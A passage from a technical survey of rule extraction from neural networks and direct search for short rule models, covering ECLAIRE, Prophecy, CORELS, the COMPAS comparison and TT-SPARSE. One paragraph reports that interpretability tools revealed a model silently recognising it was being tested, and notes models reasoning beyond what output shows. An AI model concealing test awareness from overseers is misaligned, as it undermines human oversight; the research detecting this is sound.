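| | DeepRED | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | REM-D | 4.2% | 4.0% | 13,144 | 1,577 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

The networks were 96.6% accurate on XOR, 97.9% on breast cancer and 95% on letters. The paper also gives 97.9% for particle detection, which must be a mistake if the other figures are right. ECLAIRE's rules for that task had 94.6% fidelity and 91.4% accuracy, but by the counting argument in the previous section, rules with that fidelity to a 97.9% accurate network would be at least 92.5% accurate.

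The XOR task shows most clearly what access to hidden units can add. Each case consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above one half. Neither number predicts the answer on its own, so a method that chooses one input at a time to split on has no basis for choosing either. The query-based method predicted the same answer for every case. The other methods could split on the network's hidden units, which had already combined the two numbers.

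The benefit was much smaller on the four other two-class tasks, where ECLAIRE's fidelity was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points higher than the query-based method's and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On letters, it did worse than the query-based method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that with 26 classes, too few cases satisfy each hidden-layer rule for a tree to learn when it applies. Adding the raw inputs as another layer raised fidelity to 64.7%, above the query-based method's 60.3%, but the 1,842 rules were still about 30 percentage points less accurate than the network. DeepRED and REM-D did hardly better than guessing on this task.

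Rule counts also varied widely for the two older methods. On XOR, the standard deviation of REM-D's rule count across the five test splits was 6,281, nearly twice the average, whereas ECLAIRE's was 16. Small changes in the training data can produce a considerably different tree, and DeepRED and REM-D multiply those differences at every substitution.

### Keeping the hidden layers in the rules

Another way to avoid the explosion is to keep the intermediate conditions and never substitute them. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, turn a network into a logic program with a set of rules for each layer. In their small example, a network with two yes-or-no inputs learns to output 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The extracted program amounts to this:

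- The output is 0 if unit A in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise.
- Unit A is at most −0.37 if unit B in the first hidden layer is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
- Unit B is at most 0.22 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 if both are 1.

The output is therefore 0 exactly when the inputs are equal. The program also shows that one unit in each layer is enough to explain the result. Trieu and Son used this kind of information on a harder artificial task, where the answer depends on three of ten features. They counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules, found that few units mattered, and cut the hidden layer from 128 units to 10. The smaller network was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% before the cut.

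The rules were less accurate than the networks, scoring 94% against 96.3% on the XOR task and 83.4% against 91.9% on the harder one. Trieu and Son call the rules' fidelity high, defining fidelity as the rules' accuracy divided by the network's. On the harder task, that ratio is 91%, but the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 75% to 91.5% of cases. The program grows in proportion to the network, which is far better than exponential growth, but the program for a large network is still too long to read.

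*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules about a hidden layer's activations rather than the network's inputs. It records the activations of one layer for many inputs and grows a decision tree that predicts some property of the output, such as "the network correctly answers 5". It keeps as rules only the paths on which every training case had the property. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule with 12 conditions covered 4,332 training images of fives. On new images, it was right every time and covered 78% of the fives that the network classified correctly. A rule for the digit 2 was 95% precise but covered only 18%.

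A rule about unit 7 of a hidden layer would be useless to a doctor, but engineers can use such a rule to monitor a network in operation, for example by flagging inputs whose activations match a pattern associated with past errors.

### Translating hidden rules into clinical ones

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, try to turn rules about hidden features into rules that clinicians can read. They first train a transformer, which weighs a patient's features against one another and summarises the patient as an embedding, a list of 16 to 128 numbers. A decision tree then finds rules in the embedding, such as "if number 5 is above 0.44 and number 11 is at most −0.21, predict diabetes". To translate a rule, the method takes the five original measurements that most influence the embedding and fits a second decision tree, at most two levels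 deep, that uses them to predict which patients satisfy the hidden rule. The diabetes rule became "glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8".

The scores below are averages for individual rules. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call the measure AUC, which for a single yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of positive cases the rule catches and the share of negative cases it leaves out. Random guessing would score 0.5.

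| Data | Rules from raw features | Rules in the embedding | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (768 women) | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy severity | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Census income | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes (national survey) | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

Translated rules beat rules from raw features on five of the six data sets, but the embedding may not explain all of the gain. Of the 80 translated rules, 67 scored higher than the embedding rules they were supposed to translate, many by a wide margin. A faithful translation would score about the same as the original, so most of these are new rules that predict better. The translated rules also came from two-level trees that weighted both classes equally, while the raw-feature rules came from trees of varying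 depth. Part of the gain may come from these differences between the trees.

The embedding rules were excellent only on the heart disease data set, and translating them into conditions on raw measurements lost most of their advantage, because two conditions could not reproduce a pattern spread over many measurements. One translated rule also appears to be reversed. It predicts disease in patients with a peak heart rate above 149 and little ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise), but both are usually signs of a healthier heart. The labels may have been swapped somewhere. A cardiologist could notice this problem in the translated rule, but not in a rule about embedding numbers.

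### Proving that a rule holds for every input

All the fidelity figures so far come from samples of test cases. A rule that matches the network on every test case may still differ from it on an untested input, and safety-critical uses may require proof that no such input exists.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a rule always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, whether the rule's conditions are thresholds on single features, linear formulas or m-of-n combinations. One counterexample is enough to disprove a false rule, but confirming a true rule requires excluding every possible counterexample, and every known algorithm for this takes exponential time in the worst case.

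Checking a rule is hard because the units can be on or off in so many combinations. Once the pattern is fixed, a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method can quickly search for a counterexample. But 30 units have up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion. Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also quickly solve a famously hard class of puzzles.

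Practical solvers often do much better than the worst case. Gopinath and colleagues use one called Marabou. To prove that a pattern of activations always leads to the answer 5, their tool runs Marabou nine times, once for each other digit, to search for an input that fits the pattern but gives that digit a higher score than 5. If all nine searches show that no such input exists, the rule is proved. The search covers only a box of inputs, bounded by the lowest and highest values found among the training images that fit the rule. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the box, eventually to a single image.

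They tried this on a small digit network whose last two layers had 32 and 10 units. Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the ten-unit layer, which appears to hold the scores for the ten digits. If so, the proof shows little more than that the network outputs 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are low. The rule for 2 concerned the 32-unit layer, where a proof would be more informative. Marabou excluded six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three, after 20 minutes in all.

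Even correct rules can contradict one another or leave gaps. Wurm gives the example of two rules for a number *x*, "if *x* is at most 0, output 0" and "if *x* is between −1 and 1, output 1". They conflict at 0 and give no output at 2. Checking a rule set for conflicts or gaps is co-NP-hard.

Wurm also proves that no finite, consistent set of such rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output, such as a risk score, at every input unless that output is constant. These rules place limits on the output at each input. Wherever the output slopes, one can rearrange its values slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. A finite set of rules with linear conditions can still describe a ReLU network's yes-or-no decisions exactly, although the set may be enormous.

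### Very large models

The largest network in the ECLAIRE experiments had 248 hidden units. Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on a much larger network, CLIP, which matches images with captions. They searched one layer's 263,168 activations per image for patterns that predict whether CLIP will tell cars from trucks correctly. A rule for predicting errors was always right on the training images, but on new images it was right 36% of the time and identified 8% of the errors. With so many activations and only 97 misclassified images to learn from, it is easy to find a pattern that fits by chance.

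Rules about hidden units are also useful only if people can tell what the units represent. A 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If most units were like this, a condition such as "unit 83 is on" would have no clear meaning.

Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activations into a larger number of simpler features. This method had a problem much like DeepRED's substitution errors. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version made a language model perform only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers' activations at once, as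 a full account of the model would require, could make it even worse.

Single units may be easier to understand than researchers thought. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B, meaning the positive or negative side of a unit's output, have one main job. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but points out that the two percentages do not measure the same thing. If Cammarata is right, the conditions in extracted rules would have meaningful names. There would still be far too many rules to read, because such a model has a vast number of units and its outputs depend on many of them together.

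The leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people may catch fewer problems by reading the models' output. Smith reported a similar move at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

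*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces prose instead of rules. One copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In checks before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

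## Finding short rules directly in the data

Researchers can also search the data directly for a short, accurate rule model instead of extracting one from a trained black box. The NeuroRule experiments gave one reason to try this. Once both systems favoured short rules, imitating a network worked hardly any better than learning from patients' true outcomes.

C4.5 and CART also learn from the data, but they are greedy: they choose the question that looks best at each point. Rudin objects that such programs might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When a greedy tree predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether the program missed a better small tree or no small tree fits the data. Finding the best possible model of a given size shows which is true.

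### Error plus size

The search looks for the model with the lowest value of

training error + λ × size

where training error is the share of training cases the model gets wrong. Size can be the number of rules in a list, leaves in a tree or terms in a score. The number λ is the price of one more rule, leaf or term. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. With 5,000 records, it must correct at least 50 cases.

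The eight surgical patients from the first section illustrate how λ controls the length of a rule list. The table gives the best list of each length, with at most two conditions per rule.

| Rules before the default | Patients misclassified | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.260 | **0.400** |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.145 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | **0.030** | 0.450 |

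The three-rule list is best under the lower penalty. Under the higher penalty, the best choice is a single rule, such as "if over 60 and a smoker, predict a complication; otherwise, predict none", although it misses patients 3 and 5.

### How CORELS searches

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) solves this problem for rule lists. As Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the program starts with a set of ready-made conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and looks for the best selection and order. For the Florida arrest records discussed below, the set contained about 122 conditions, enough to form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five.

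CORELS avoids trying them all by building lists from the top down. A rule added at the bottom cannot change the predictions of the rules above it, so any mistakes those rules make are permanent. For each partial list, CORELS therefore calculates

mistakes made so far, as a share of all cases + λ × rules so far

No extension of the partial list can have a lower total than this. If this bound is no lower than the total of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins with it.

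Suppose λ is 0.01 and CORELS has already found the clinic's three-rule list, with a total of 0.03. It now considers lists that begin "if over 60, predict a complication". This rule misclassifies patient 4, so every such list has a total of at least 1/8 + 0.01 = 0.135. CORELS can discard them all without evaluating any of them.

Further bounds shrink the search:

- Every rule must decide at least a share λ of the training cases. Otherwise, deleting it would save more in size than it could cost in errors. With λ at 0.005 and 6,217 training records, each rule must decide at least 32 people's cases.
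- Lists with the same conditions in a different order leave the same cases for later rules. CORELS keeps only the most accurate order.
- Some people have identical features but different outcomes. If four of ten such people face a new charge and six do not, every possible model makes at least four mistakes on them. CORELS adds these unavoidable mistakes to its bound.

The last of these mattered most on the Florida records. With it, the program never had to search lists of more than five rules, whereas without it the program was still searching lists of ten or more when the researchers had to stop it.

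When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no list built from its stock has a lower total on the training data. Proving this usually takes much longer than finding the list. On records of New York police stops, with 46 conditions and λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds and needed 70 seconds to prove it was the best. Lowering λ to 0.0025 allowed lists of six to ten rules, and the whole run took about 27 minutes.

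The proof covers only the candidate conditions given to the program. For the Florida records, Angelino and colleagues chose the age bands by hand, with finer divisions for younger people, so the search would have missed any better cut-off they had not included. A larger set of conditions reduces that risk but slows CORELS. In one test in *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025), a neural method for choosing conditions cut the set from 275,003 to 1,409. CORELS then ran about 240 times faster, and its accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.3%.

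CORELS also applies the same penalty to a rule with one condition as to a rule with two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes later methods that instead penalize the number of literals (individual conditions), which better reflects how much a reader has to take in.

### Optimal trees and points-based scores

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a program that does the same for decision trees, with a penalty of λ for each leaf. Trees are harder to search than lists because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. GOSDT reduces the work by storing its results for each group of cases. Asking about age and then smoking leads to the same group of older smokers as asking in the opposite order, so the program solves that part of the tree only once. Rudin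 and colleagues report that on Monk 2, a standard test problem, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while GOSDT's tree had nine.

Continuous features make the search much larger. A blood pressure column with 200 different values has 199 possible cut-offs, each of which becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. Ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases that have the same outcome shrinks the search but can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues built a data set on which it lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that a search of about ten minutes could practically find optimal trees for at most thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features.

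Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which the gain averaged one to two percentage points, though it reached ten points on some data sets. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) argues that greedy methods are often optimal or nearly so. Babbar and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost to greedy choices is lost near the top of the tree. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly there and chooses greedily further down, which makes it over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods with little loss of accuracy. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that stopping an optimal search early is riskier, because it can leave an unfinished tree that is worse than a greedy one.

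RiskSLIM searches for points-based scores, and produced the five-condition arrest score described in the first section. It gives each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for each feature with nonzero points. It measures error by penalising confident wrong probabilities most heavily, rather than by the share of mistakes. Ten features allow 21¹⁰ combinations of points, about 17 trillion. Fitting an ordinary weighted formula and rounding the weights is easier, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate scores. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they count for more than a single weight of 1.

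### Three rules beside COMPAS

The best-known result for direct search concerns COMPAS, a secret risk score used by US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. A sample questionnaire asks how often the person has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46% of them did. The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine. Seven of the ten lists were nearly identical to the CORELS list in the first section. They predict a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The researchers counted a COMPAS score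 of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as predicting a new charge.

| Predictor | Inputs | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation across test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | More than 130 | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| "No new charge" for everyone | None | About 54% | – |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so this is a tie. Dropping sex as an input made little difference. The list then predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three. All ten rounds produced the same list. Random forests and seven other learning programs were not significantly more accurate than CORELS either, but they used the same few features, so their results don't show whether the other COMPAS inputs contain useful information. The COMPAS result is better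 evidence of that, since COMPAS had those inputs and still did no better.

The comparison favours CORELS because it learned from the same county's records, with the outcomes known, whereas experts designed COMPAS beforehand. Reducing a ten-point scale to yes or no also discards some of the information COMPAS gives a judge. The result therefore shows that a rule short enough to fit on a card could have given a court in Broward County equally accurate yes-or-no predictions, but not that COMPAS is worthless everywhere.

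Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three items it is about 3%. However, a single mistake can matter more in a short list, where recording four prior offences instead of three can reverse the prediction, while one wrong answer among 130 may barely change the score. But a judge can check three facts against the file and see what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores that too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

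COMPAS is a weak benchmark, since both predictors are wrong for about one person in three. Angelino and colleagues accept that justice data do not currently support highly accurate predictions. The predicted outcome is also a new charge rather than a new crime. Some crimes never lead to a charge, some charges are mistaken, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be charged for the same behaviour.

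The rules can also be unjust, even though anyone can read them. The first one predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences. None of the lists uses race, even when it was available as a condition, yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges much more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the Black people in the records were younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6. People can see in the rules how age and past crimes affect the predictions, and can argue over whether prior offences are a fair basis for detention, but reading the rules does not settle that argument. The rules also don't show whether detaining someone would prevent a crime, because they predict outcomes without modelling their causes.

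### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

A black box may be unnecessary for easy cases even if it helps with hard ones, so rules can partially replace it by handling the cases they cover. The model in *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) predicts "yes" if any positive rule applies, "no" if only negative rules apply, and uses the black box's prediction if no rule applies.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) presents HybridCORELS, which lets the user set the minimum share of training cases that the rules must decide. One of its models for the Broward County records has three rules. They predict no new offence for people aged 30 or over with no prior offences, a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior offences, and no new offence for people aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest decides the rest. The rules decided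 42.7% of test cases, and the whole system was 68.1% accurate, better than the forest alone. On two sets of census data, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, hand some leaves of a decision tree over to the black box, with a penalty for each case handed over. Suppose a leaf holds 100 patients, its own prediction is wrong for 20 and the black box is wrong for 12. With a penalty of 0.05 per patient, the total for handing the leaf over is 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the leaf goes to the black box. With a penalty of 0.10, the total is 22 and the leaf keeps its own prediction. Converting an ordinary CART tree in this way worked about as well as two more elaborate methods, and the three differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average across 15 data sets.

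*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) uses a black-box model's prediction whenever the model's confidence is above 0.6, and uses rules for the remaining cases. FOLD-R++, a program that learns general rules with exceptions, produces the rules. One of them classifies a patient as not having heart disease if a thallium heart scan is normal and the peak heart rate is above 71, unless one of seven exceptions applies. One exception covers patients with a certain type of chest pain and at least one affected major vessel.

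The table shows average accuracy over ten random splits of each data set. Where there are two figures, the first is for the black box alone and the second for the hybrid. SVM stands for support vector machine, a method that separates classes with a boundary.

| Data | Rules alone | SVM | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3% | 63.5 → 71.3% | 80.9 → 80.2% | 79.4 → 79.4% |
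| Autism screening | 93.4% | 72.6 → 94.0% | 97.5 → 97.7% | 97.4 → 96.1% |
| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 95.2 → 95.4% | 93.6 → 94.4% | 96.4 → 95.5% |
| *E. coli* proteins | 95.2% | 57.1 → 87.5% | 92.5 → 94.7% | 96.3 → 96.5% |
| Kidney disease | 62.0% | 91.4 → 93.1% | 95.3 → 95.5% | 100.0 → 99.9% |

The largest gains came from adding rules to a model that performed badly. On the autism data, the SVM's accuracy and F1 match those of a model that gives everyone the same answer. On heart disease and *E. coli*, the rules alone beat the SVM hybrid, so adding the SVM only hurt performance. Adding rules made the random forest significantly worse on autism and breast cancer. On three of the five data sets, the most accurate system was a black box without rules, and on the other two a hybrid led by less than 0.2 points.

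This design also explains less than HybridCORELS, where anyone can read which cases the rules decide and why. Here the black box's confidence determines which cases the rules decide, and its confident predictions remain opaque. The system prints a rule-based account of those predictions, but the account can contradict them. For one breast cancer patient, the network correctly predicted a malignant tumour while the accompanying rules supported "benign".

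### When extraction is still needed

For a table of a few thousand records with meaningful features, direct search is the better first step towards replacing a black box. It is simpler than training a network and then imitating it, and if no short model is accurate enough under the conditions set for the search, completing the search proves it. But direct search cannot explain a black box that is already in use. The three Florida rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, but they don't show how COMPAS reaches its scores. Direct search is also impossible for anyone who can query a model but cannot obtain records with outcomes, such as an outside auditor or a hospital that receives a model without its training data.

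Having many continuous features also makes the search harder, but this difficulty can be reduced. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a boosted model, a black box that adds up many small trees. The cut-offs in those trees indicate which cut-offs are worth searching. The final tree still learns from the true outcomes rather than the black box's predictions. Gradient-based training avoids listing possible cut-offs by adjusting them in small steps.

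Noisy labels matter most when data are scarce. With λ at 0.005, a rule for the Florida records must correct at least 32 cases, which is unlikely to happen by chance. With 270 heart patients, it needs to correct only two. A higher λ guards against rules that fit noise, and learning from a network's smoother predictions can also help. Neither helps when the labels are wrong in a consistent way. A network trained on new charges learns to predict charges rather than crimes, and any rules extracted from it will also predict charges.

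## Networks that are trained to become rules

Gradient-based training can also produce rules directly. Researchers build a network whose parts represent conditions, the logical operators AND and OR, and votes. They train it on the true outcomes, then translate the trained network into rules. They want a readable model that trains on large data sets as easily as an ordinary network.

### Why logic is hard to train

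Networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates a gradient, meaning how much the error would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A logical rule can't change in small steps, because a condition is either in the rule or not. Suppose a rule includes the condition "smoker" whenever a certain weight is above 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the rule, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves, even if adding the condition would make the rule much better.

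The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, makes the hard choice and leaves "smoker" out. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, replaces the hard step with a smooth function, such as the weight itself. If including the condition would reduce the error, the weight now rises. In five steps of 0.05, it goes from 0.30 to 0.55, and the condition enters the rule. But the gradient is for a different function from the one making the predictions, so a step may not reduce the real error.

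### Learning conditions, order and gates

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, introduced RRL, a network that learns which conditions belong in each rule. It starts with random cut-offs for every continuous feature. Layers of "and" and "or" units combine the resulting conditions, and a final layer adds up the weights of the rules that apply. In the soft version of an "and" unit, each condition contributes a factor

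1 − *w*(1 − *h*)

where *h* is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, and *w* is the degree to which the rule includes it. The unit multiplies these factors. A failed condition contributes 0 if the rule fully includes it, 0.7 if *w* is 0.3, and 1 if the rule leaves it out.

Long products make the gradients vanish. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and the gradients shrink with the product. RRL therefore replaces the product *v* with 1/(1 − ln *v*), which here gives 0.087. Plain straight-through training also fails, because a hard rule with two failed conditions stays false when either one is removed, so both gradients are zero. RRL uses gradient grafting instead:

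change in weight = −η × (slope of error against the hard model's output) × (slope of the soft model's output against the weight)

where η sets the step size. The first slope comes from the rules that people will read, and the second from a smooth model whose gradients rarely vanish.

NeuRules, from Xu, Walter and Vreeken, in *Neural Rule Lists*, learns the cut-offs, the conditions in each rule and the order of the rules together. It has no hard forward pass. Training starts with a soft rule list and gradually hardens it by lowering a "temperature" *t*. The condition "*x* is between *a* and *b*" is true to the degree

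1 / (1 + e<sup>(*a* − *x*)/*t*</sup> + e<sup>(*x* − *b*)/*t*</sup>)

If the limits are 0.4 and 1 and a patient's value is 0.35, the condition is 0.38 true at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.12 true at 0.025. When the temperature is near zero, the condition is false. Each rule also has a priority. Early in training, several rules contribute to a prediction according to their priorities, but by the end, the applicable rule with the highest priority alone determines the prediction. One rule learned from heart disease records predicts disease for patients who have no chest pain at rest or during exercise and whose ST depression is between 0.88 and 5.24.

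Logic-gate networks learn which operation each gate performs. A gate with two yes-or-no inputs can compute 16 functions, including "and", "or" and "exactly one". During training, each gate assigns a probability to each function and outputs the weighted average of their results. After training, it keeps only the most probable function, which can change its output. For example, if a gate ends training with 40% on "and", 35% on "or" and 25% on "exactly one", the weighted average for the inputs 1 and 0 is 0.60, but "and" alone gives 0.

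Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that almost half of a differentiable logic gate network can remain unused on a standard image task. Adding random noise and a straight-through estimator reduced the loss from hardening the gates by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) fixes gates gradually, using each gate's predicted effect on the task to decide when it is safe to do so. These networks are mainly designed for efficient image classification, and although a large circuit of gates is exact logic, it is no easier to read than a large set of weights.

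Evidence on the accuracy of these methods is mixed. Across 13 data sets, Wang and colleagues found that RRL performed about as well as two leading boosted-tree programs. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, which presents a competing method called FLARE, compared rule learners and tree models on 42 data sets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. RRL averaged 70.0 and NeuRules 65.8, while ordinary CART trees averaged 73.5 and boosted trees almost 79. Training one rule learner with another's gradient method rarely helped. RRL mostly predicted a single class when trained with straight-through gradients, which supports Wang and colleagues' reason for avoiding them.

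### Inside a TT-SPARSE node

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) limits each unit to a few inputs from the start of training, which avoids the explosion of input combinations in unit-by-unit extraction. A unit with six inputs has only 64 combinations to check.

The program first turns each continuous feature into four to six yes-or-no inputs, such as "blood pressure above 120" and "blood pressure above 140". Every node holds a score for every input and uses the *k* inputs with the highest scores. This choice is as discrete as any rule, so the backward pass replaces it with selection probabilities:

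π<sub>*i*</sub> = σ(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/τ + *c*)

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is an input's score, σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ is a temperature, and the program sets *c* so that the probabilities add up to *k*. Suppose a node must choose two of four inputs with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, *c* is 0 and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The forward pass uses only the first two inputs, but the third still receives a gradient, so training can raise its score until it replaces the second.

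The node multiplies its chosen inputs by weights, adds a bias and switches on if the total is above zero. For example, inputs *a*, *b* and *c* might have weights of 2, 1 and 1, with a bias of −1.5. After training, the program writes out the node's truth table, which has 2<sup>*k*</sup> rows for *k* inputs.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Total | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −1.5 | off |
| no | no | yes | −0.5 | off |
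| no | yes | no | −0.5 | off |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 | on |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 | on |
| yes | no | yes | 1.5 | on |
| yes | yes | no | 1.5 | on |
| yes | yes | yes | 2.5 | on |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s method for simplifying logic, then merges "on" rows that differ in a single input. The last four rows reduce to "*a*", and the fourth and eighth reduce to "*b* and *c*". The printed rule is "*a* or (*b* and *c*)", an "or" of "ands" with three literals.

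A node of this kind can fit only 104 of the 256 possible functions of three inputs. It cannot fit "exactly one of *a* and *b*", for example. Soegeng and colleagues built a more flexible node that fits all 256, but the simpler node predicted better on 24 of 27 data sets.

The final prediction is a weighted sum of the nodes and the original features. After training, the program removes small weights and readjusts the rest. One model for heart disease is shown below, with rounded cut-offs.

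| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.04 |
| Chest pain unrelated to angina | −0.83 |
| Angina during exercise | +0.97 |
| Flat ST slope | +1.13 |
| (cholesterol below 168 and ST depression at least 3) or (no typical angina and ST depression at least 3) or (neither typical nor atypical angina, and cholesterol below 168) | +1.40 |
| (peak heart rate at least 177 and ST depression below 2.25) or (atypical angina and cholesterol below 225) | −1.03 |

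A patient with exercise angina and a flat ST slope, who meets none of the other conditions in the table, scores −1.04 + 0.97 + 1.13 = 1.06. The function σ converts this score to a 74% probability of heart disease. The table also shows that low cholesterol can raise the predicted risk, which a doctor should question. One possible cause is that missing readings were recorded as zero, which would count as below 168.

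### When the printed rule differs from the network

Soegeng and colleagues describe the conversion to rules as exact, but if an input pattern never occurs in the training data, the program may treat its output as "on" or "off", whichever gives the shorter rule.

Suppose no patient in the training data has *b* and *c* without *a*. The simplifier can then set the fourth row of the truth table to either value, and setting it to "off" shrinks the rule to "*a*". The rule and the node match on every training case, but they differ on the first new patient who has *b* and *c* without *a*. If the node adds 1.4 points, the difference multiplies the odds by about four, so a patient with a 20% risk according to the printed rules would have a 50% risk according to the network.

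Some unseen patterns are harmless because they are impossible, such as blood pressure above 140 but not above 120. Others are rare and can appear in new patients. This becomes more likely as *k* grows, since a training set has to cover 64 patterns for a node with six inputs but only eight for a node with three.

Keeping every row of the truth table would make the conversion exact but the rules longer. Nodes with six inputs averaged 19.2 literals without the shortcut and 7.1 with it, while nodes with three inputs averaged 3.0 and 2.3. An organisation could also test the accuracy of the printed rules separately, then discard the network and use the rules instead.

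### TT-SPARSE against a black box

Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-SPARSE with TabM, a neural network for tabular data that works as an ensemble, on 28 data sets. The table shows eight of them. The bike rental task is to predict a number, so its measure is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. The others use AUC. In the last column, the starting value counts as one literal.

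| Data | Cases | TT-SPARSE | TabM | Literals in TT-SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 9 |
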